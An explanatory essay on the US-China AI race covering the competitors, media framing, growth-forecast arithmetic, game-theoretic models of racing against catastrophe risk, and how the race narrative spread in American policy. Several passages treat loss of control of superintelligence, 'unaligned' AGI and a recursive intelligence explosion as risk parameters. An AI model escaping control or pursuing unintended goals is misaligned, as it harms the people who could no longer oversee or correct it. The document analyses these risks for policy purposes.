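# The AI race: competitive framing, growth expectations and risk-taking

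## Who is competing, and how growth forecasts are expressed

The "AI race" is the popular name for the competition among companies and among countries, above all the United States and China, to build more capable artificial intelligence. Officials, executives and investors cite the race to explain how much they spend and how fast they move. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, opens by describing the two countries as "locked in a contest" that will shape the global balance of power for decades.

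Many of the same people expect AI to speed up economic growth. Their forecasts range from a fraction of a per cent a year to more than ten per cent. These forecasts matter to the race because extra growth is a large part of what a winner could gain, so there is little economic reason to hurry if AI adds little to output.

### The competitors

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. A company can lose this status if its models stop improving. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts only three companies in the contest for the frontier, all American: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also train their own models.

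The Chinese side has more competitors, some with unusual backgrounds. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain model families, and in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan joined them with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul stresses that these companies compete with one another as hard as they compete with the Americans.

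Many Chinese developers publish their models as open weights. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. The American leaders mostly keep their weights private and sell access instead. The split is not perfectly national, since Amazon released a downloadable model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It still shapes the competition, because a rival can study a downloadable model, adapt it and offer it cheaply.

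All of these developers need computing power, which other companies supply. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and Huawei is its main Chinese challenger. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own huge data centres and rent them out, so Amazon and Google supply some of the firms they compete against. Suppliers and developers sometimes want different things. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, contrasts the positions of Anthropic, which wants tighter limits on China's access to chips, and Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November and argued that tighter limits would only push China to make its own. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

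The two governments also compete, using different tools. Washington bans the sale of the most advanced American AI chips to China. On 16 November 2026 it also restricted remote access to such chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries. The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Beijing backs its own chip industry and runs a national programme, "AI Plus", to use AI in factories, hospitals and schools. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly as a general-purpose technology for the whole economy.

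Measured by the models that the public can use, the competitors are months apart. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a common index and found that on 3 December the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level an American model had reached 93 days earlier. Other measures give longer gaps, and companies may hold stronger models that they have not released. The gap in computing power is much larger. Rhodium Group expects the United States in 2027 to have about seven times the computing power available to Chinese firms if Washington bargains with Beijing, and about twelve times if it enforces its controls strictly.

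### What they are trying to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than any human. People who describe a race often place the finish line at one of these two points, though the competitors have never agreed where AGI begins.

OpenAI has the most economic definition of AGI: "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Kagi News, *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate*, 2026). *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese essay on when AGI can count as having arrived, compares this with two other approaches. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, grades systems on five levels of performance and generality. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and ties the idea to risk.

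These differences began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that at the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and would not formally declare that it had been reached. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Test results do not settle whether Astra is AGI either, because there is no agreed threshold. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the rules. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in an OpenAI set-up that let the model carry its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores are impressive, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said that it did not claim Astra was AGI.

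### Framing, with one example

Framing an event means choosing which side of it to put first. That choice steers the reader towards one comparison over others, and can do so even if every statement is true.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters (also called weights), it was by far the largest downloadable model. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

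China Daily's headline, *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026), treats the model's test results as progress. On the same day, the South China Morning Post published *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), which reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". This story is about a rival catching up, which naturally raises the question of what America should do about it.

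A journalist could also have covered Kimi K3 as a product, leading with its price and uses without mentioning its country of origin. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a September piece on Chinese downloadable models in general, comes close to this, since its headline goes on to call them "drastically cheaper to use". But the headline also gives their distance from the American frontier in months, and real coverage tends to mix frames in this way.

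Race framing describes AI development as a contest in which what matters is arriving first. This is a claim about the situation, which can be true or false, rather than a choice of emphasis. Kimi K3 may well have narrowed a gap, but benchmark scores can't show whether the gap matters or to whom.

### How growth forecasts are stated

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Growth forecasts normally refer to real GDP, which leaves out the effect of rising prices. Each year's growth compounds on the last, so an economy that grows at a rate g for n years ends up (1 + g)ⁿ times its original size. Ten years of 2.5% growth would make an economy 1.025¹⁰, or about 1.28, times its original size.

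| Growth per year | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.28 | 28 |
| 3.5% | 1.41 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.59 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 6.19 | 3.8 |

The United States has seen growth rates like those in the upper half of the table. It last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists, AI experts and others that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The rates in the lower half are unfamiliar, and several economists in the survey pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. At 20% a year, an economy would grow more in four years than the American economy would in 28 years at 2.5%.

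Small slips in wording can greatly change what a growth forecast means. Suppose growth is 2.5% a year and someone says AI will raise it by 10%. Taken literally, this means growth rises to 2.75%, and output after ten years is 1.31 times today's. If the speaker meant 10 percentage points, growth rises to 12.5%, and output after ten years is 3.25 times today's. The speaker could also mean that GDP itself will end up 10% higher than it would have been without AI, with no date given.

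That last kind of statement describes a level effect, a one-time rise in output. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate. Suppose AI makes the economy 7% larger than it would otherwise have been, with the gain spread evenly over ten years. This adds only about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year (the tenth root of 1.07 is 1.0068). After that, growth returns to its old rate, and the economy stays 7% larger than it would have been without AI.

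If the extra 0.7 points a year never stop, the economy is again 7% larger after ten years than it would have been, 14% larger after twenty and 22.5% larger after thirty. The statistics for the first decade are the same in both cases, so telling them apart in advance requires a theory of what AI does to the economy.

Some economists forecast total factor productivity, or TFP, instead of GDP. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It rises when people get more out of the same workers and machines. The usual way to connect it to GDP is a sum:

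GDP growth = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

Suppose capital earns a third of all income and labour two thirds. If TFP grows by 1%, capital by 3% and hours worked by 0.6%, GDP grows by 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4%. If companies then build so many data centres that capital grows by 4.5% instead of 3%, GDP growth rises by half a percentage point with no change in TFP. So a building boom can lift GDP before AI has made anybody more productive.

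A TFP forecast differs from a GDP forecast because higher productivity makes new investment more profitable, so investment tends to rise too. In the textbook growth model, with the shares above, a lasting extra percentage point of TFP growth eventually adds 1.5 points to GDP growth. For scale, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that American TFP growth rose by 0.6 points during the computer boom of the late 1990s.

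Finally, forecasts can be unconditional or conditional. An unconditional forecast is a person's best estimate taking every possibility into account, while a conditional forecast assumes that a particular scenario comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists for both. In its "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The median economist forecast annual growth of 3.5% in that scenario and 2.5% unconditionally. At the higher rate, the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion rather than $43.7 trillion.

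A newspaper could print either number under the headline "What economists expect from AI". Only 2.5% would deserve it, because on average the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of just 14%. An unconditional forecast is in effect a weighted average:

unconditional growth = p × growth in the scenario + (1 − p) × growth otherwise

With p at 0.14, growth of 3.5% in the rapid scenario and 2.5% overall implies growth of about 2.3% in all the other cases. This is a rough estimate, since the survey's figures are medians and averages across many people. If growth in the rapid scenario were 10% and everything else stayed the same, the unconditional forecast would rise only to 3.4%. A reader who saw only that figure would expect a modest boom, and wouldn't know that the forecaster saw a one-in-seven chance of unprecedented growth.

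### The two questions

In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (Sweet, 2026, *Who'll win AI race?*), the economist Jason Furman said he doubts that the AI race has a finish line, and that nobody can win it without one. But he also thinks that having the very best model matters a great deal for cybersecurity and espionage. Someone can reasonably hold both views, and together they show why we need to check case by case whether "race" accurately describes what companies and governments are doing, and if so, which of them are racing and over what.

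Describing AI development as a race can also change how governments behave. A government that believes it is in a race will spend more and move faster. Its rivals will notice and may do the same, whether or not there is anything to win.

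## When competition in AI is a race and when it is not

Competition is a race if four things are true. At least two parties are trying to win. There is a finish line, a point at which somebody has won. There is a prize that the first to arrive gains and later arrivals don't. And each party does better by going faster, even after counting the risks its own speed creates.

When competition in AI is described as a race, people tend to forget about the risks, because in a footrace running faster is always better. But a mountain climber who hurries to beat a rival to the summit can fall.

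### Four older contests

The space race of the 1960s meets all four conditions. The American and Soviet governments both wanted to win, and a Moon landing was an indisputable finish line. Scott notes in *Beyond the Space Race* that milestones like this gave the contest a clear end, which AI development lacks. The prize was mostly prestige, which would go to whoever landed first. Speed was dangerous (three American astronauts died in a launch-pad fire in 1967), but only a few crews faced the danger, and both governments thought the prize was worth the risk.

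Patent races are an even clearer example. Suppose two drug companies are working on the same molecule. In most countries the first to file gets the patent, and a rival that files a week later has little to show for years of research. Each company therefore has a good reason to hurry, even though hurrying costs money and the two together may spend more than the patent is worth.

Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. The wartime effort to build the first atomic bomb had a finish line, but the build-up afterwards didn't. The two superpowers kept adding weapons for decades because neither wanted to fall behind. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, traces the idea of an "arms race" to the late 19th century, when Britain built warships to keep its naval lead and its European competitors built them to match. An arms race like this has no winner, but it rewards speed throughout because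 being behind is dangerous. So a contest without a finish line can still have most of the logic of a race, the main difference being that the competitors never reach a point where they can stop.

The atomic bomb also shows why the conditions for a race include risk. A philosophy teacher's forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), describes how some of the bomb's builders feared it would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Before the first test, they calculated that the probability was small. If it had been large, nobody would have gained by testing a bomb first, however much they feared their enemies.

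Electricity was hardly a race. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that Thomas Edison may have "won" it, since he got rich, but says that the balance of power between countries didn't change and that every developed country has electricity today. Countries did gain by adopting electricity sooner, but that gain didn't depend on adopting it before other countries. A French factory with electric motors was just as productive whether or not a factory in Ohio had installed them first.

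| | Trying to win | Finish line | Prize for being first | Does speed pay, despite the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space race | Two governments | Moon landing | Prestige | Yes |
| Patent race | Rival inventors | Filing date | Exclusive rights | Usually |
| Nuclear build-up | Two governments | None | Security while ahead | Both governments thought so |
| Electricity | Companies, but hardly nations | None | Profits for a few inventors | Yes, whatever others do |

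Many people in AI are trying to win, at least at the American companies, though what the Chinese government wants is less clear. It is much more doubtful that there is a finish line. Furman told Sweet that he expects the competitors to be "constantly racing". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a country could win a lasting victory in a military AI race only by permanently disabling its rival, which would mean conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Few people who talk about winning the race seem to have this in mind.

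The United States and China may also be competing in more than one race. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five, including one to innovate and another to integrate AI into the economy. A country could lead in some of these races while trailing in others.

Still, the nuclear build-up also had no finish line, yet its participants had strong reasons to keep up. The lack of a finish line therefore doesn't determine whether AI developers should hurry. That depends on the prize and the risk, and a simple game-theoretic model shows how the two interact.

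### A game with two developers

Two developers are competing for a prize worth 100. Each chooses to go slowly, with careful testing, or to go fast, and neither knows what the other will choose. If they choose the same speed, each wins half the time. If only one goes fast, it wins 80% of the time. There is also some chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything and leaves both with nothing. So each developer's expected payoff is:

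chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning × 100

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if both developers go slowly, 15% if one goes fast and 25% if both do. If both go slowly, each can expect 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5. If only one goes fast, it can expect 0.85 × 0.8 × 100 = 68, and its slow rival gets 0.85 × 0.2 × 100 = 17. If both go fast, each gets 0.75 × 0.5 × 100 = 37.5.

Going fast brings a developer 68 instead of 47.5 if its rival is slow, and 37.5 instead of 17 if its rival is fast. The rival can reason the same way, so both go fast and end up with 37.5 each, when they could have had 47.5 each if both had gone slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer is more likely to win than before, and the risk of catastrophe has risen from 5% to 25%.

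The result changes if speed is more dangerous. With risks of 5%, 45% and 60%, going fast alone brings only 44, so a developer whose rival is slow should be slow too. But if the rival goes fast, staying slow brings 11 and going fast brings 20. Each developer should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. This is called a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both do better if they hunt the stag, but it makes sense for a hunter to try only if he trusts the other to turn up.

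Suppose the risk of disaster is 5% if both developers go slowly, 80% if one goes fast and 95% if both do. Each developer then does best by going slowly, whatever its rival does. If the rival goes slowly, a developer's payoff is 47.5 for going slowly and 16 for going fast. If the rival goes fast, the payoffs are 4 and 2.5. Game theorists call this a harmony game.

| Catastrophe risk if nobody / one / both go fast | Rival slow: go slow | Rival slow: go fast | Rival fast: go slow | Rival fast: go fast | Game |
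|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 15% / 25% | 47.5 | **68** | 17 | **37.5** | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% / 45% / 60% | **47.5** | 44 | 11 | **20** | Stag hunt |
| 5% / 80% / 95% | **47.5** | 16 | **4** | 2.5 | Harmony |

(Bold marks the better choice against each type of rival.)

Going fast against a slow rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80%. That is worthwhile as long as the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays above five eighths of what it was, which here means a risk of catastrophe below about 41%. Going fast against a fast rival raises the chance of winning from 20% to 50%, which is worthwhile unless adding a second racer cuts the remaining chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than 60%.

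The size of the prize doesn't affect the players' choices in this game. If the prize were 200 instead of 100, every number in the table would double and every choice would stay the same, because a catastrophe would destroy the larger prize too. So if catastrophe and losing are both worth nothing, the enormous stakes are not a reason to race, though people often cite them as one.

The gap in value between first and second place does matter. So far the loser has received nothing. If first place is instead worth 100 and second place 80, with the earlier mild risks of 5%, 15% and 25%, two slow developers get 85.5 each, and a developer that goes fast alone gets 81.6. Against a fast rival, staying slow brings 71.4 and going fast brings 67.5. Staying slow is now better whatever the rival does, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a harmony game, even though the risks are the same. The change happens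 when second place is worth about 67.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a similar game for two countries. They write A for the value of being first, B for the value of being second, x for a slow country's chance of beating a fast one, and c for the harm that racing does to both. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

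(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a stag hunt, which they call a coordination game, if c is larger. With x at 20% and a gap of 100 between first and second, the left side is 30. So racing tempts both countries as long as they expect it to cost them less than 30.

Their model can't produce a harmony game because they assume that a single fast country creates the whole risk, so a second one adds no danger and might as well race too. If two rushed projects are much more dangerous than one, however, a country can have a selfish reason to hold back even while its rival races.

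### Racing without being in a race

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued for years that AI developers may be racing without being in an arms race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she starts with an ordinary arms race, in which a side loses one unit by building weapons and the better-armed side takes ten from the other. Building is always the better choice. She then supposes that building any weapons destroys everything. In that case, nobody should build, even if a rival plans to.

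In Grace's intermediate case, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything. A side that builds alone can expect to lose one unit, because it loses one by building and its even chances of losing ten and gaining ten cancel out. If both build, each loses six. A side that holds back while the other builds loses ten. This is a stag hunt, so the best choice is to copy the rival. Grace acknowledges that she made these numbers up. She argues that nobody can tell which game AI developers are playing without some idea of the odds, so it is far from obvious that they should hurry.

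*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people do from what it is in their interests to do. In one example, a room full of champions play chess as hard as they can at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and their strategy is a mistake. In another, cities haul wooden horses through their gates, each determined to get one before its enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

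The distinction matters because people use the race to justify putting others at risk and giving up on agreements with rivals. Both justifications hold only if racing is in the competitors' interests; the fact that they are racing is not enough.

One reply is that a developer's incentives depend partly on what its rivals do. In a stag hunt, a developer who sees the other going fast should go fast too, even though both could have done better by going slowly. The Harris School of Public Policy at the University of Chicago describes a model in which companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They would suffer in a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. In the same model, however, a company that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down as well.

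Grace argues that safety work can be worthwhile even for a developer whose rival won't slow down, because it can spread to the rival. In one of her models, "unaligned" AGI, meaning AGI with goals its makers didn't intend, has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with something mediocre. The rival spends everything on capabilities and nothing on safety. You can choose anything from no safety work, with a 50% chance of being first, to full safety work, with no chance. In this model, the best choice is full safety work, though most people would probably say you should race. Half of your safety work carries over to the rival, and it is better for the rival to win with some safety than for you to win with none. Grace admits that her models "probably aren't very good", and this result depends heavily on the carry-over, so it wouldn't hold if the rival ignored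 everyone else's safety research.

Another reply is that the danger may be small, or that the people in charge may think so. How small would it have to be? The philosophy teacher's post has a formula for this. Let W be how good winning is and D how bad doom is, both compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Building alone stops being worthwhile when the probability of doom is above

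W / (W + D)

The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, and an agreement to hold off can last without enforcement if each side is confident that the other is complying.

The formula compares building alone with nobody building. You don't lose to a rival in either case, so the formula doesn't include how bad losing would be. This is surprising, because people often cite the fear of losing to China as the reason for racing. That fear still matters once you suspect that the rival is building, because holding back could then mean losing.

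The post's author thinks doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, and notes that Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more. On those numbers, both men are at or past the point where a deal makes sense. But a commenter argued that an individual leader might see it differently, because someone who expects superintelligence to save them from dying of old age has a lot to gain by building it soon. The author conceded that this could be true of company chiefs.

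Grace argued in Time in 2023 that it makes little difference to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that it may matter enormously to the researchers and investors involved. So the companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma, while everyone else would be better off if all the companies slowed down.

Governments face the same problem with different stakes. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. The government considers being at China's mercy just as bad as losing control, so if it puts its own survival first, it will build. But if inspections could bring the 20% below 10%, the same government would be safer holding back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think the situation is closer to a stag hunt, and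 that the hard part is trust.

I think Grace is right that seeing developers race is poor evidence of an arms race. Her argument is much weaker as advice to one developer acting alone, unless that developer can influence its rivals or they will use its safety work.

### The prize of lasting dominance

The largest proposed prize in the AI race is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists this as one of three ideas that became popular in American policy circles, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage," in a passage quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

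Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require a very sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. The jump would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not at its enemy's mercy.

Experts disagree about whether AI could do that. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report fears that it could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't networked, which makes them hard to disable with a cyberattack. These predictions are informed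 speculation, since nobody has built a superintelligence.

Even if the prize is real, a jump in AI capability sudden enough to overwhelm a nuclear power would leave developers little time to check that they could control the system. It would also give rivals a strong reason to attack the data centres first. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the assumptions that make the race worth winning also make it dangerous. In the two-developer game, a wider gap between first and second place therefore comes with higher catastrophe risks, which push the game away from a prisoner's dilemma.

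### The prize for companies

Investors are after a more ordinary prize, a dominant position in a huge market. Furman told Sweet that AI companies' valuations and spending are what one would expect from firms competing for a "winner-take-most" market like search or social networking. He doubts AI is such a market. Facebook had powerful network effects, meaning that each new user made it more useful to everybody else. But a person who uses Claude loses nothing if their friends use ChatGPT, and switching between the two is fairly easy.

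Being first can even help competitors. Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson's best example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It was the company's first "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

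Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads rest on factories, capital and manufacturing know-how that nobody can download. Training a frontier AI model also takes an enormous number of chips, so a company might keep a lead by owning more computing power even if all its ideas leaked.

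So far, though, the leading companies keep overtaking one another, which is evidence against a large first-mover advantage. The people involved may still gain a great deal from being ahead. Furman points out that having the best model affects a company's market value, and so determines who becomes a millionaire or a billionaire.

### The prize for nations

Furman compares frontier models to cars that keep getting faster. A racing driver cares whether a car can do 400 or 500 miles an hour, but almost everybody else would be happy with 100. The second-best model would therefore usually be good enough outside cybersecurity and espionage, and the share of users who need the best one may shrink as models improve.

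In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, raises a country's productivity only when many different industries learn to use it. This takes decades and many ordinary engineers. In Ding's account, the United States overtook Britain because it spread new machinery widely through its economy, while Germany, which led in advanced chemistry, gained less. Japan later excelled at making consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States used computers in more of its economy and pulled ahead again. On this view, the country that adopts AI most widely will gain the most from it, even if another country invents the best model.

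A country can gain more from using AI widely than from having the best model first. Suppose that full adoption of AI would raise a country's output by 10%, and that partial adoption would bring a proportional share. A country that has the best model but uses it in a fifth of its economy would gain 2%, while one that gets the same model a year later but uses it in half of its economy would gain 5%.

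Ding's history is a limited guide to AI because in all his cases people had to learn the new technology and install it. AI that could redesign a factory by itself might spread much faster, and then early access would matter more.

The estimated value of a head start in AI depends on the growth forecast. Suppose two countries would each grow by 2% a year without AI, and one gets AI a year before the other. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, the late country ends up about 0.5% poorer than if it had started on time. If AI adds ten points, it ends up about 9% poorer. In both cases the gap stops widening once the two countries are growing at the same rate. So for ordinary economic purposes, a head start is worth roughly the extra growth during it. A three-month head start would be worth a little over 2% of output if AI adds ten points to growth, and about 0.1% if it adds half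 a point.

Three months is a realistic gap for models that the public can use, given the 93 days between the best downloadable model and its American equivalent. Followers also pay much less. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 on a new frontier model would cost about $77 a year later and $6 a year after that. A country can benefit without its own frontier developer, because its companies can download open-weight models.

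### When AI improves AI

All of this assumes that a three-month lead stays a three-month lead. The best argument against that assumption is that AI can help build better AI. Rendall and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, and the better systems that result speed it up further. The loop could also include chip design and manufacturing. They think the work of coding agents at AI companies may already show the early stages of this loop. If the loop runs fast enough, the result is an "intelligence explosion".

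When AI capability grows faster, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose one developer is always exactly three months behind another. If capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, the leader is about 19% ahead. If it starts to double every month, the leader becomes eight times as capable as the follower. The gap widens even though the follower hasn't slowed down, because the leader reaches the period of faster growth first.

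Whether the lead lasts depends on how capability grows. If it keeps doubling every month, a leader with a three-month head start stays eight times ahead. If the doublings speed up, the gap widens. If progress runs into a limit, the follower reaches the same limit three months later and the lead disappears. Arbel and Tokson expect limits. They point out that technologies usually show diminishing returns, and that AI developers will still need chips, factories and electricity, which AI can't produce by writing better code. Rivals will also soon have self-improving systems of their own.

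A temporary lead could still be decisive if the leading developer used it to do something rivals couldn't reverse, such as disabling their AI projects. The leader might also stop releasing its best models, which would give followers less to copy and could extend a three-month lead. Stolen weights or leaked methods would shorten the lead again.

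## How the story of a race with China spread, and what China is doing

The United States and China are in a race only if both are trying to win. American officials and executives have mostly assumed that both are since 2017, and have used this assumption to argue for many policies, some of which contradict each other. China's actions only partly fit the story.

### From a Chinese plan to an American one

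In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed the plan at once. Transformer's history of the race story cites a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as important as the space race. The same year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

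Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, brought China into the debate about regulation in 2018. Senators had called him to testify after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors" working under different rules. Companies have made similar arguments in response to proposed AI rules ever since.

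Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) had already warned, in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They treated the rhetoric as a danger separate from an actual race, but accepted that it reflected real changes, including China's announced ambitions.

The story gained official standing in 2021 with the report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, led. The commission wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial suppliers, and it called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

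Earlier U.S. restrictions had started with particular Chinese firms. In October 2022, the Biden administration went further with controls that directly targeted the computing power behind frontier AI, and it extended them in 2023 and 2024 (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

ChatGPT came out a month after the first controls, and the meaning of the race began to change. In 2017 it had mostly meant leadership in a promising industry, but now key members of the administration increasingly had AGI and a decisive strategic advantage in mind. In 2024, seven years after Altman had warned of a secret Chinese project, Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues report.

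Both sides of the argument still cite two events of 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which alarmed investors and officials. Donald Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same.

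R1 was also ambiguous evidence about the chip controls. DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with the controls. One could conclude that the controls had failed because Chinese engineers could work around them, or that the controls had been too loose.

The administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", in July 2025. Its opening line says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. At about the same time, the administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) says the decision angered many of Washington's national security experts.

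### Who used the story, and for what

The fullest study of these events is *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It calls technology companies and their allies "power brokers" in the US-China race, and traces how people in the industry used the threat of China and which policies they were promoting at the time. Lu's article in Transformer, which draws heavily on the study, follows the argument through congressional testimony, advertisements, lobbying papers, government appointments and political donations.

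| Policy | Some of its advocates | How it was meant to help beat China |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting chip exports | Biden administration, Anthropic | Deny China the computing power for AGI |
| Allowing more chip exports | Nvidia, David Sacks | Keep other countries using American technology |
| Buying more military AI | Palantir, Scale AI | Put AI into weapons and operations first |
| Regulating AI lightly | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Let American companies move faster |
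| Loosening copyright rules | OpenAI | Give American models more training data |

Military suppliers were among the first to use the story of a race with China. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. During this period Scale won a $249 million defence deal, and Palantir, which makes software for armies and intelligence agencies, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "Must Win the AI War".

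Opponents of regulation used the argument even more widely. They presented China both as a country that regulates too much and as one that would race ahead if America regulated. In the Senate's 2023–2024 hearings on AI, the chief executive of DeepMedia warned against adopting Chinese-style regulation, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test the safety of powerful models before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

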